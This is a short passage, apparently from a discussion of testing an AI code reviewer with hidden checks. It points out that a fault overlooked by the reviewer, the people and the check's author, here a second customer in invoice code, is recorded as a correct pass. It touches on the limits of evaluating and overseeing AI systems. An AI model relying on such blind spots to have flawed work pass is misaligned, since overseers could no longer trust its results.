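Finally, no test can count a fault that everyone involved overlooks. If the reviewer, the people and whoever wrote the hidden check all fail to think of a second customer, the evaluator will record that the reviewer correctly passed the invoice code.
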